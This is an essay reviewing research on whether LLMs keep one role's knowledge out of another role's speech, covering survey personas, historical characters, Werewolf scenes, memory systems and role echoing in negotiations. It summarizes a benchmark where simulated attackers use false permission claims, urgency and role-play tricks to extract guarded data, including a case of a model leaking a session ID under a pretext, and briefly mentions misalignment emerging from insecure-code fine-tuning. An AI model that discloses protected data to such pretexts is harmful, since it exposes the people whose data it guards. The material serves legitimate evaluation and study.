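Companies have started to use models as survey respondents by putting a short description of a person in each prompt. Some of these people are supposed to be unfamiliar with the product. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's knowledge of the product still affects the ratings it gives in these roles.

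The researchers collected obscure but real items in six areas, including food supplements, household chemicals and companies, and invented a fictional item with a similar name for each. Psyllium husk, a plant fiber, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded 697 of 1,158 candidate names because at least one of the models under study answered that it recognized them. This left 178 pairs. The real item had a good record in 88 of them and a bad record in the other 90. Five models from OpenAI and Google rated the items from 1 to 7 in character.

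In the strictest condition, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. Two of the models were then asked in character, in 96 questions each, whether they knew 24 of the real items, and neither ever answered yes. Across all five models, the respondents still rated real items with good records 0.32 points above their twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive for every model, from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

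For items with bad records, the average difference was close to zero (0.08), but it combined two opposite results. Respondents rated real household chemicals 0.57 points less safe than their twins, while they rated themselves 0.63 points more likely to buy from real companies than from their twins.

Lee and colleagues explain this with two effects. An item may get a boost $f$ for seeming familiar, and the facts about it may move its rating up or down by $s$. The differences for items with good and bad records are then

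$$d_{\text{good}} = f + s, \qquad d_{\text{bad}} = f - s$$

so $f$ is half their sum and $s$ is half their difference. For household chemicals, $d_{\text{good}}$ is 0.29 and $d_{\text{bad}}$ is −0.57, which gives $f = -0.14$ and $s = 0.43$. The respondents reacted to the hazards. For companies, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so $f = 0.57$ and $s = -0.06$. They preferred companies that exist, whatever their record. This calculation assumes that good and bad facts have effects of the same size. Lee and colleagues also compared groups of areas only after they had seen the average, so the pattern needs a new test.

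In Zhang's scenes, either twin could be the true one, so any effect of the wording of the glove and the broom cancels out. Here, one name is always real and the other always invented. A person who has never heard of psyllium husk can still tell that a husk is part of a plant, and might reasonably prefer it to a "humb". The names do seem to carry such clues, because even without any description of a respondent, the models rated invented twins of good items 0.79 points above invented twins of bad ones. Some of the 0.32 points may therefore come from inference from the name, and only a survey of people who don't know the items could measure how much.

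The effect is also small. Respondents described as experts, who could use the model's knowledge, rated items with good records at least 2.8 points above those with bad ones. Most of that knowledge seems to have stayed out of the ignorant respondents' ratings. But someone who surveys a thousand simulated people to detect a small difference between two products could easily mistake 0.3 points for a real preference.

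No other role in these surveys holds a secret. The respondent draws on what the model learned in training, so giving each respondent a separate context, as the surveys already do, can't prevent that.

### Shakespeare and the chess prodigy

The same problem is more obvious with characters from the past. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 real and fictional characters, including Shakespeare, Confucius and Don Quixote, from five cultural regions. The historical characters answered questions about modern things, such as smartphones, and about later people or characters.

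For example, a model playing Shakespeare is asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, and should answer no. In a separate call, it is asked who taught her chess. The five options are the true answer (Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage), three false ones, and "I cannot answer that question", which the model should choose when playing Shakespeare.

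The last two columns give the percentage of cases in which a model correctly had its character deny knowing the subject but then didn't decline to answer the question about it.

| Model | Correctly denied knowing | Correctly declined to answer | Denied but answered: people and characters | Denied but answered: modern things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 87.8 | 4.5 |
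| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 60.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 53.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 30.1 | 18.2 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the six models, rarely answered questions about things like smartphones after denying knowledge of them while playing a historical character. Both answered after a denial far more often when the question was about a person or character.

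Not all of these answers show that the model used information in its weights. GPT-4o gave about 571 such answers to the 732 questions about people and characters (78.0%), but only 60 were correct. A model can choose a wrong option without having any information about Beth Harmon. For GPT-5.5, 519 of about 643 were correct, and for Gemini, 388 of about 407, far more than guessing would produce.

Han and colleagues checked whether the models had these facts by asking the same questions again with the model playing the person each question was about, such as Beth Harmon. GPT-5.5 repeated the correct answer in 510 of its 519 cases and Gemini in all 388. Qwen3-8B did so in only about half of its 101 cases, so it may have guessed some of them.

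The test format probably encourages leakage. The prompt includes instructions to select "the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say, which conflict when Shakespeare doesn't know the answer. In open conversation, he could ask who Beth Harmon is. Zhang's characters could reply freely and many still leaked, but their secrets were in the context, so their leak rates don't show how often characters would volunteer facts from the weights.

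Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4o both questions about people and characters in one conversation. After its character denied knowing the person, it declined the second question 80.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% in separate calls. They caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier answer. Either way, both tests used the same weights and differed only in the text in the context.

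## What keeps one role's secrets out of another role's speech?

If a role shouldn't know something that is in the model's context, the developer can instruct the model not to use it, have the model work out what the role knows before it speaks, or write software that removes the secret from the context. The methods that rely least on the model have worked best in tests, but software needs an accurate record of what each role knows to remove the right information.

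### Instructions

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. They reduced leakage in the small open-weight models that Zhang tested, but much of it remained. In Study 2, a written rule next to the access flag lowered net use by 18 to 38 points for unheard speech, hidden actions and private messages, but by only 4 points for speech in an unknown language.

A rule about a secret usually has to mention it, which puts it in the context. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, the specification for a story based on *Raiders of the Lost Ark* reserved Indiana Jones's fear of snakes for a later scene, but the model had him complain about snakes while he was still in the temple. (The film is famous, so the model might have done this without the rule too.)

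Instructions to keep a secret are tested harder when somebody is trying to get it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on guarding a restricted resource, such as a salary database. The prompt lists the authorized users, with instructions to give them the full content, refuse everybody else and always verify who is asking. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the users, and all their requests reach the guarding model in one context. In some versions, unauthorized users falsely claim permission, insist the matter is urgent or try a role-playing trick. There are 216 scenarios, with up to ten rounds of conversation.

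In this test, one assistant serves several people, rather than one model playing several roles. The assistant is allowed to have the secret and must decide whom to tell, so its failures are closer to self-disclosure than to cross-role leakage. But the secret is in the context, as in the full-view arrangement, and only an instruction protects it.

In the table, privacy is the percentage of unauthorized users to whom the model gave neither the secret nor permission to access it. Utility is the percentage of authorized users who got the content they asked for.

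| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

None of the 26 models scored above 95 on both protecting private information and serving authorized users. GPT-5.2 never leaked any, but it failed almost four in ten authorized users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came closest to doing both.

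Several models' privacy scores fell as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Yang and colleagues compared the first and last responses in the same conversations for five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 to 77.8 and Qwen3-30B from 99.4 to 92.6, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o-mini lost about a point each and GPT-5.2 stayed at 100. More rounds also give attackers more attempts, so the decline doesn't show that length alone weakens an instruction.

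In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a user access to a vault. After the user invented a pretext, the model revealed the vault's session ID while still saying that direct access was prohibited. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model applied the rule to the vault but not to the information in it.

GPT-5.2's perfect privacy score also depended on who else was in the conversation. When Yang and colleagues removed the other users, it gave secrets to a lone attacker in 32% of conversations. It also served 99.5% of authorized users when they were alone, compared with 60.3% when others were present. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users reminds the model of the policy. It seems at least as likely that GPT-5.2 shares less with everyone when several people are asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on privacy, scoring 89.6 with a lone attacker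 and 78.3 with other users present. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked with one set of participants will work with another.

### Having the model filter the scene

Most models answer correctly when asked what a character can perceive, so a natural remedy is to have them work this out before they speak. Zhang's list-first prompt has the model "list only what X can perceive and understand right now", where X is the character's name, and then answer from the list. In Study 1, this cut net use by 64.7% on average, leaving about a third of the leakage.

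The prompt prevents leaks only if the list leaves out the secret. Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B wrote such lists and then leaked almost nothing. When the character couldn't understand the speech, GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 53%. When the character couldn't hear the speech, six of the 11 models listed it as heard in 39% to 93% of cases. Only two models had often been wrong when asked directly whether the character could hear it, so at least four of the six made a mistake in their lists that they seldom made when answering yes or no.

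The list rarely kept the characters from using what they were entitled to know. When a working translator gave them access to foreign speech, the list reduced their use of it by an average of only 2 points, though the drop was 5.1 points for Chinese.

Zhang also had six models filter the scene for the character before they replied. Each table cell gives net use in points, then permitted use.

| Why the character lacks the fact | No filter | Written rule | Self-filter |
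|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody said it out of earshot | 57.2 / 89.7% | 34.4 / 93.4% | 47.7 / 93.5% |
| Somebody said it in an unknown language | 31.0 / 91.5% | 32.3 / 95.6% | 2.0 / 62.9% |
| Somebody hid the item out of sight | 45.7 / 79.3% | 27.2 / 96.6% | 22.2 / 81.5% |
| Somebody sent it in a private message | 56.8 / 94.2% | 31.3 / 96.8% | 4.8 / 53.0% |

Self-filtering nearly stopped leaks from foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed this information when the character was allowed to know it. As a result, permitted use fell by 28.6 points for foreign speech and 41.2 points for private messages. Unheard speech mostly got through the filter.

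This pattern suggests the models filtered partly by the type of event and didn't always check whether the character had access to it. A foreign sentence or a private message looks more like something to leave out than a plain English remark does. In Werewolf, a filter like this could remove the night talk from Boris's own view, so he would no longer know why he and Anna chose Greta.

Zhang tried these filters only on open-weight models. The proprietary models that kept the boundary without help might also write better lists.

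### The character view

If the software already records what each character can access, it can do the filtering itself. Zhang calls the result a *character view*. For example, if Alex puts the glove in the church, and Mira can see him but not what he is holding or where he puts it, her view leaves out the glove and its location.

1. The scene record contains the whole event, with a flag saying that Mira can't see the item or its destination.
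2. The software checks the flag. If Mira had access, it would copy the event into her view unchanged.
3. Since she doesn't, it replaces the event with what she can observe: "Alex appears to put something away."
4. The model receives Mira's character sheet, the rewritten event and her companion's question. The glove and the church are no longer in the context.

If Alex sends a private message, Mira's view includes only the fact that he is sending one. If he speaks Japanese and she doesn't, it includes only the fact that he says something in Japanese. If he speaks out of earshot, her view omits his speech entirely. In that last case, Qwen3.5-9B has Mira reply that she hasn't received the latest findings, whereas with the full record it had her repeat where the glove was.

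Across the 11 open-weight models, the character view lowered mean net use over the four kinds of scene from 60.7 points to zero, while permitted use rose by 0.6 points. In the search test on four models, changing the hidden place shifted the characters' choices by less than 1 point with the character view, compared with 49 to 63 points when the model saw the full record.

The zero result follows from the method, because a scene and its twin are identical once the hidden fact is removed. The experiment was still needed to test whether characters could use what they were allowed to know, and it found that they could.

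Deleting the hidden events altogether also stopped the leaks. But in the four models Zhang used to compare the two methods, characters then mentioned what they could have observed, such as Alex putting something away, in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% with the character view.

The replacement text can itself reveal a secret. In Zhang's scenes, Mira can see Alex sending a message. But if the software for a game of Werewolf wrote "Boris sends a private message" into Dora's view of the night, it would expose Boris as a werewolf even though the content of his message stayed hidden.

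### Memory for characters from novels

A character from a novel may need to remember hundreds of events, so a developer can't put all of them in the context. *Staying In Character* describes a memory system for 50 characters from eight novels. The system stores 12,468 facts, each with a list of the characters who can know it. A character is listed if they took part in the event, observed it, or belong to an organization where the fact is public, or if the fact is common knowledge. For example, when Drebber goes to Euston Station in *A Study in Scarlet*, the list includes Stangerson, who travels with him, and Jefferson Hope, who follows them.

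When the model plays a character, the software retrieves only facts whose list includes that character and first-person summaries of scenes the character was in. If these don't support an answer, the model has instructions to say so in the character's voice.

The test uses the multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier, with GPT-5-mini playing the characters. The characters could know the answers to 2,442 of the questions and should decline to answer the other 1,944.

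| What the software gave the model | Correct answers to questions the character could answer | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| A character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Results of an ordinary search of the book | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| The memory system | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| The memory system, any character can retrieve any fact | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| The memory system, random access lists | 30.5% | 77.2% |

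An ordinary search retrieves facts relevant to the question, regardless of which character knows them. With this search, the characters declined only 10% of the questions they should have. The comparison with the memory system is somewhat unfair, though, because the same kind of judgment about who has access to a fact determines both what that system retrieves and which answers count as correct. The researchers checked those judgments themselves, without independent annotators.

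The last two rows are more informative because they use the same facts as the full system. Removing the limits on access lowered correct refusals from 81.2% to 49.8%. Random lists did more harm overall than no limits, because characters lost facts they needed. These characters still declined 77.2% of the questions beyond their knowledge, but a character who has lost most of the relevant facts will decline many questions anyway.

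Even with the correct lists, the characters answered almost a fifth of the questions they should have declined. When the context held only a profile and no facts retrieved from the book, they answered most of those questions, so the model must have guessed or used what it had learned about these novels in training.

### Relabeling the speakers

A model that writes for several roles can also lose track of which one it is playing. Luo and Laban address this with the relabeling step in SPASM. The software stores each line with the name of its speaker. Before a role speaks, the software makes a copy in which that role's own lines have the label "self" and the other speaker's lines have the label "partner". If $s_k$ is the speaker of line $k$, $c_k$ is what they said and $\phi_i$ assigns the labels for role $i$, that role receives

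$$C_t^{(i)} = \big((\phi_i(s_k),\, c_k)\big)_{k=1}^{t}$$

Luo and Laban looked for *echoing*, in which one speaker starts to talk as if it had the other's role. Human annotators found it in 9% to 82% of conversations with an ordinary transcript, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the relabeled history. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with the relabeled history, so the annotators may have missed some cases.

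This method keeps roles distinct but hides nothing, because every $c_k$ stays the same. If Boris's night talk is in the history, Dora's copy contains it too, with the label "partner". To keep secrets as well, the software would have to store the set $V_k$ of roles entitled to each line and leave out the rest:

$$\tilde C_t^{(i)} = \big((\phi_i(s_k),\, c_k)\big)_{k \le t,\ i \in V_k}$$

For the werewolves' night talk, $V_k$ contains only Anna and Boris. For everything said at the table, it contains all the surviving players.

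### Keeping the access record correct

Zhang's character view depends on a correct access record. If the record wrongly gives Dora access to the night talk, the software puts all of it in her context, and nothing warns the model of the mistake. Bugs can have the same effect, as when negotiation software publishes a party's scratchpad because a tag is missing, or when a Hangman host's private notes are still in the context when the model starts to play the guesser.

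The rules of a game usually determine who can know what, but in an open-ended story this has to be decided for every new event. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes a system that, as it writes, adds new events to a shared record of the story, determines which characters have access to them, and keeps a separate view of what each character knows and believes.

The software also has to update the record when a secret comes out in public. Otherwise, the other players will act as if Anna had never blurted out that she and Boris picked Greta.

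Characters must still be able to deduce things, which is a good reason to filter the model's input rather than its output. Software that deleted every line in which a villager correctly named a werewolf would also delete correct deductions, and it would still let through a vote based on a hidden card. In *Staying In Character*, the prompt for the final reply lets a character go a small step beyond the retrieved facts, but the character's words must show that step. Anyone checking for leaks can then see whether the facts support the conclusion.

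### What separation costs

The character view needs no additional calls if the model already speaks as one role at a time, and it often shortens the context. Separate contexts take more computation than a script, where the model writes every role in one context. If seven players produce 4,000 tokens of public talk, the model encodes those tokens once for a script but seven times for separate contexts, or 28,000 tokens in total, even if the software reuses earlier encodings within each context.

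The developer can avoid part of this computation by starting every prompt with the rules and the public talk and ending it with the role's private information. The roles can then share the encoding of the public part, which can't contain anybody's secret because no secret comes before it. The reused encodings in the prisoner's dilemma experiment described earlier lacked this protection.

Memory systems also use more tokens and take longer to reply. In *Staying In Character*, an average reply took 3,881 tokens and 6.4 seconds with a memory system, compared with 1,655 tokens and 3.0 seconds for a model with only a character profile. These figures don't include building the memory.

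Separate memories also take up more storage, because the software saves the same event once for every character who witnessed it. *Agentsensus* (Pan, 2026) merges these copies into one record that belongs to all the witnesses. In simulations of four story worlds, including *Hamlet*, this system wrote 22% to 44% fewer entries than the closest alternative, and its stories were judged about as good or better. Merging could cause a leak if the witnesses noticed different things. If Chen heard a whole conversation and Dora only half, a merged record would have to keep track of which half she heard.

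## Do leakage rates show whether the roles are separate agents?

A leakage rate doesn't show whether Dora and Boris are separate agents or one agent playing both roles, partly because "separate" could refer to the information the roles have access to, the information they use, or their goals. Software that gives Dora only her own view of a game stops Boris's card from affecting her vote, but this doesn't establish that they are separate agents, just as a leak wouldn't establish that they are one.

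### Access, use and goals

*Access* is separate if Boris's card is not in the context of the call that writes Dora's line. Anyone can check this by reading the prompt. A high leakage rate shows that access was shared, provided the test rules out deduction and luck, but a low rate doesn't show that access was separate, because the card may have been in the context but not used.

*Use* is separate if the card is in the context but changing it doesn't change what Dora says or does. A leakage rate measures this, but only for the scenes, questions and prompt layouts in the test.

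*Goals* are separate if Dora's lines serve the village while Boris's serve the werewolves. Leakage rates are very weak evidence of this. Suppose Dora votes against Boris because his card is in the context, while Boris defends himself as well as he can. She has used information she shouldn't have, but to help the village, so the two roles share information and still pursue opposite goals. Conversely, a buyer who never learns the seller's minimum could still start to argue for a higher price, which serves the seller.

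### What high and low rates leave open

High leakage doesn't establish that one agent is behind both roles, because roles played by different models could leak too. Suppose a Google model writes Boris's lines, an Alibaba model writes Dora's, and the developer gives both models the full scene record. Dora may well use Boris's card, since small models from both companies used hidden facts in Zhang's scenes. The two roles don't even share weights, and the leak would happen because the Alibaba model was given the card and failed to ignore it.

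Low leakage doesn't show that the roles are separate agents, because a single agent can also keep one character's knowledge from another. A crime writer knows who the murderer is from the first page and can still have her detective accuse the wrong man. Similarly, a single controller following the rule "Dora hasn't seen the cards" would produce the same lines for Dora as a separate agent who hadn't seen them.

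*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes a similar case in which two people play Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at bards, and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, who follows her everywhere. An observer can predict much of the game by treating the Queen and Cadenza as people with beliefs and desires. Keeling and Street still count two minds instead of four, because explaining the game in terms of the two players is simpler and more robust.

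Low leakage can still be weak evidence for separate agents. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{separate agents})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{one controller})}$$

If separate agents always pass a leakage test and a single controller passes half the time, a pass doubles the odds that the roles are separate agents. A pass doesn't change the odds if a competent controller always passes too. Five of the six proprietary models in Zhang's study rarely leaked, which a rule like the novelist's would be enough to explain.

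Zero leakage between separate contexts is even weaker evidence. A model that repeated its entire prompt in every reply would still never reveal Boris's card while playing Dora, because the card isn't in Dora's prompt. The software prevents the leak by withholding the card, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle the card if it had it.

### More telling evidence

A person who is out of earshot doesn't hear what was said, however the scene is written down. Whether Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech depended on the layout of Zhang's scene record, so its zero in one layout didn't come from a general ability to keep Mira's knowledge apart from the rest of the scene. But a low leakage rate in every layout wouldn't show that the roles are separate agents. Four proprietary models hardly leaked in either of Zhang's layouts, and a careful novelist would also avoid leaks while writing all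 the characters alone.

A role's choices may show that it is using a secret even when its speech doesn't. Suppose Mira says she heard nothing and then walks straight to the church. That would suggest the model controls what Mira may say, but not what she acts on. Zhang's search test can't show this pattern, because the four models whose choices shifted also leaked in speech. Running the same test on GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7 would be more informative, because they almost never leaked in speech.

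Dietz and colleagues trained a second persona that reported a secret the first persona concealed. This is the clearest case of personas sharing information but having different aims. However, the second persona ran with an adapter, so this is weaker evidence about roles that differ only in their prompts.

### Separate information, swapped roles

Roles can merge even when no private information passes between them. In *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. Each agent had its own instructions, scoring rules and tools, and the software passed only messages between them. The researchers paired each of 22 customer agents, built on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with each of three seller agents, producing 66 pairings and over 2,500 conversations.

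GPT-4o then checked the conversations that ended in a deal (93% of the total) for echoing, the failure that Luo and Laban tried to prevent by relabeling the speakers. In one conversation, a customer who had just booked a room told the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy battery cells but sent the supplier a proposal to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

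Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in every domain. GPT-4o's rate was 58% in car sales but only 17% in supply contracts, and GPT-5's stayed between 2% and 10%. In medical consultations, where one agent played a doctor and the other a patient, most models didn't echo at all. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

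Written reasoning made little difference. Models echoed in 37.7% of conversations without it and in 32.8% with it, and more reasoning effort didn't help. Telling customer agents that they weren't responsible for the hotel's success didn't stop Gemini 2.5 Flash from echoing either. Making each agent state its role in a separate field of every reply worked best, lowering the rate to about 9% for the GPT and Claude Sonnet models.

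The exact rates depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 conversations. But on another sample, three other judge models found echoing in 38% to 46% of conversations, while GPT-4o found it in 28%, so the true rates may be higher.

It is less clear that the customers' goals changed along with the way they spoke. In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer replied as if it were the seller, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer accepted, so the buyer still saved $1,000.

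Two hotel bookings support the same conclusion. A customer who echoed the hotel paid $160 for the night, while the customer that Shekkizhar and colleagues present as a good example of staying in role paid $175. If both had the $150 budget in the printed prompt, the customer who stayed in role did worse by its own scoring rules.

Echoing may also come too late to affect the price. The customer who welcomed the hotel as if it were a guest had already secured the room for $140. On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, in conversations that lasted 9.6 turns. Comparing what customers paid with and without echoing would test Shekkizhar and colleagues' claim that echoing undermines the customers' goals.

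The researchers suspect that the echoing comes from training. Companies train models to serve customers, so a model playing the customer may drift back to the more familiar role. Customers did echo more often than sellers, but the researchers had picked sellers that rarely echoed, so the comparison isn't fair. The partner's role in these experiments also resembles the model's usual one, which makes it hard to tell imitation from habit. An experiment could separate the two by having models play two hotel guests who negotiate a room swap. If one guest still offered to assist with the booking, habit would be the better explanation.

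The experiment shows that roles can merge even when each has separate information. The two agents usually ran on different models, so the experiment isn't evidence that shared weights cause roles to merge.

### Simulators and personas

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what, if anything, these roles belong to. On the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in a 2022 essay, the model resembles a law of physics that governs everything in a scene equally. It will write a werewolf as readily as a villager, so neither character's goal is a good candidate for the model's own. Shanahan and colleagues draw on this essay and conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down" and that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals.

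If they are right, a leak from Boris to Dora shows only that the simulator writes both roles from the same information. It isn't evidence of a hidden player who wants the village to win.

Even a single role may require the model to keep track of who knows what. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer with two buyers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the model must lie to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know. A model that is good at this could use the same skill to keep Dora ignorant of Boris's card, even if Dora isn't a separate agent.

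The best reply to the simulator view is that training a model to be an assistant can weaken the distinction between simulator and character. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before this training, and they allow that the distinction may start to break down afterwards. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a newer account, the persona selection model, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2026. According to this account, a model learns to play many characters because this helps it predict text, and later training strongly favors one of them, the helpful assistant. When a model playing a customer starts to offer assistance in the middle of a negotiation, its behavior fits this account well.

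Beckmann and Butlin also review evidence that a model's characters depend on identifiable patterns in its internal activity. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it sometimes gave misaligned answers, such as anti-human opinions, to questions on other subjects. Versions trained on secure code did not. Later work traced this change to a direction in the model's activity that makes it generally behave like an evil character.

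Some of this work gives more direct evidence about goals than a leakage rate does. One group found a direction that tracks how much the model likes a task. When the model acts as the usual assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. The signal for phishing becomes strong when the model plays an evil persona. The same direction therefore seems to represent different preferences for different personas. Another group found that a direction for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona.

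These methods could test whether the novelist comparison is right. While the model speaks as Mira, who didn't hear Alex, researchers could check whether it internally marks "the glove is in the church" as true. If it does and Mira still says nothing about the glove, the model is behaving like a novelist who knows where the glove is but keeps it out of Mira's dialogue. If it marks the claim as true only when Mira heard Alex, the roles are separated in the model's internal state as well as in what they say.

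### Do the characters bleed into each other?

Lopez argues in *The Bleeding Mind* that training on text pushes a model to mix its characters' information. Writers leave out irrelevant details, so anything a text mentions is likely to matter later. In Lopez's example, Alice says she is going to bake a cake, Bob privately feels guilty about the omelette he had that morning, and Alice opens the fridge. The model infers that there are no eggs left, so what it writes for Alice depends on a thought she can't know about.

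This isn't quite leakage, because Alice can see into the fridge. The scene doesn't describe what is there, so the model uses Bob's thought to fill in something she is entitled to know. It would be leakage if Alice put eggs on her shopping list before opening the fridge.

A commenter objected that Lopez gave no examples of a character using information it shouldn't have, and asked how anything could leak to an assistant that is allowed to read the whole conversation. Lopez answered that the model forms a guess about what the user wants, and the assistant may then treat this guess as what the user intended. This is a plausible explanation for assistants that misread a request with great confidence, but Lopez doesn't test it.

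Lopez accepts that a model could learn to respect the boundaries between characters, and most of the proprietary models that Zhang tested seem to have learned this. Even where information leaks between characters, they may still want different things. For example, Alice wants to bake a cake whether or not the model used Bob's thought to write her lines.

### How many subjects are there?

Beckmann and Butlin ask which part of the system would have the beliefs and desires, if anything does. Candidates include the model itself, the *virtual instance* (the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware), and the *thread* (the conversation itself, which continues even if the company switches models halfway through). The philosopher David Chalmers thinks we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to such threads, according to *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Lehigh University's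 announcement of his lecture. He compares them with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home.

For a seven-player game of Werewolf, these views give the following counts.

| What counts as the subject | One script | Seven separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 1 |
| The virtual instance | 1 | 7 |
| The thread | 1 | 7 |

None of these numbers depends on the leakage rate. On all three views, a script has the same single subject whether Dora never uses Boris's card or the script is full of leaks.

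Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the other two candidates because a model writes each word using stored results from its processing of all the earlier words. By their count, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 such channels by its 101st token. These channels can carry plans as well as facts. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", it chose "rabbit" before it began the line, and this plan shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. In a script, the channels run from Boris's card, and from any plan the model has formed for him, to every word of Dora's, but none run between separate contexts.

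The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the steps of a conversation don't make up one lasting mind, because little more than the transcript connects them. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the results the model stores as it processes the conversation connect the steps much more richly. A defender of Birch could reply that the transcript and the weights already determine those results, and Beckmann and Butlin themselves note that a new server can rebuild them almost exactly by rereading the transcript. Leakage tests can't settle whether the steps form one continuing mind, because that is a question about identity.

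They also propose two views on which the subject is a persona, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. Their personas have a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, recognizable when it reappears. Many characters don't qualify, and a villager invented for one game might well be among them. On these views too, Dora could keep every secret without being a separate subject.

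Leakage rates matter more on the view Keeling and Street defend. They think a character plausibly has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the most efficient way to make accurate and robust predictions. In the invented vote from earlier, Dora picks a werewolf far more often when the cards are in her context. Someone who treats her as an ordinary villager will therefore predict her votes badly, and would do better to assume that an author who has seen the cards is choosing them. Treating Dora as a separate person predicts her votes better when she leaks less.

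But by Keeling and Street's own reasoning about Dungeons and Dragons, this isn't enough if fewer minds explain the game equally well. They argue that characters in chats between a user and a model are different, because describing the hardware or the model's functions doesn't predict the conversation as efficiently. A critic could answer that we can predict a Werewolf script very well by assuming one author who keeps track of who knows what. Keeling and Street also place the character's mind in the exchange between a user and a model, and a script has no user taking part.
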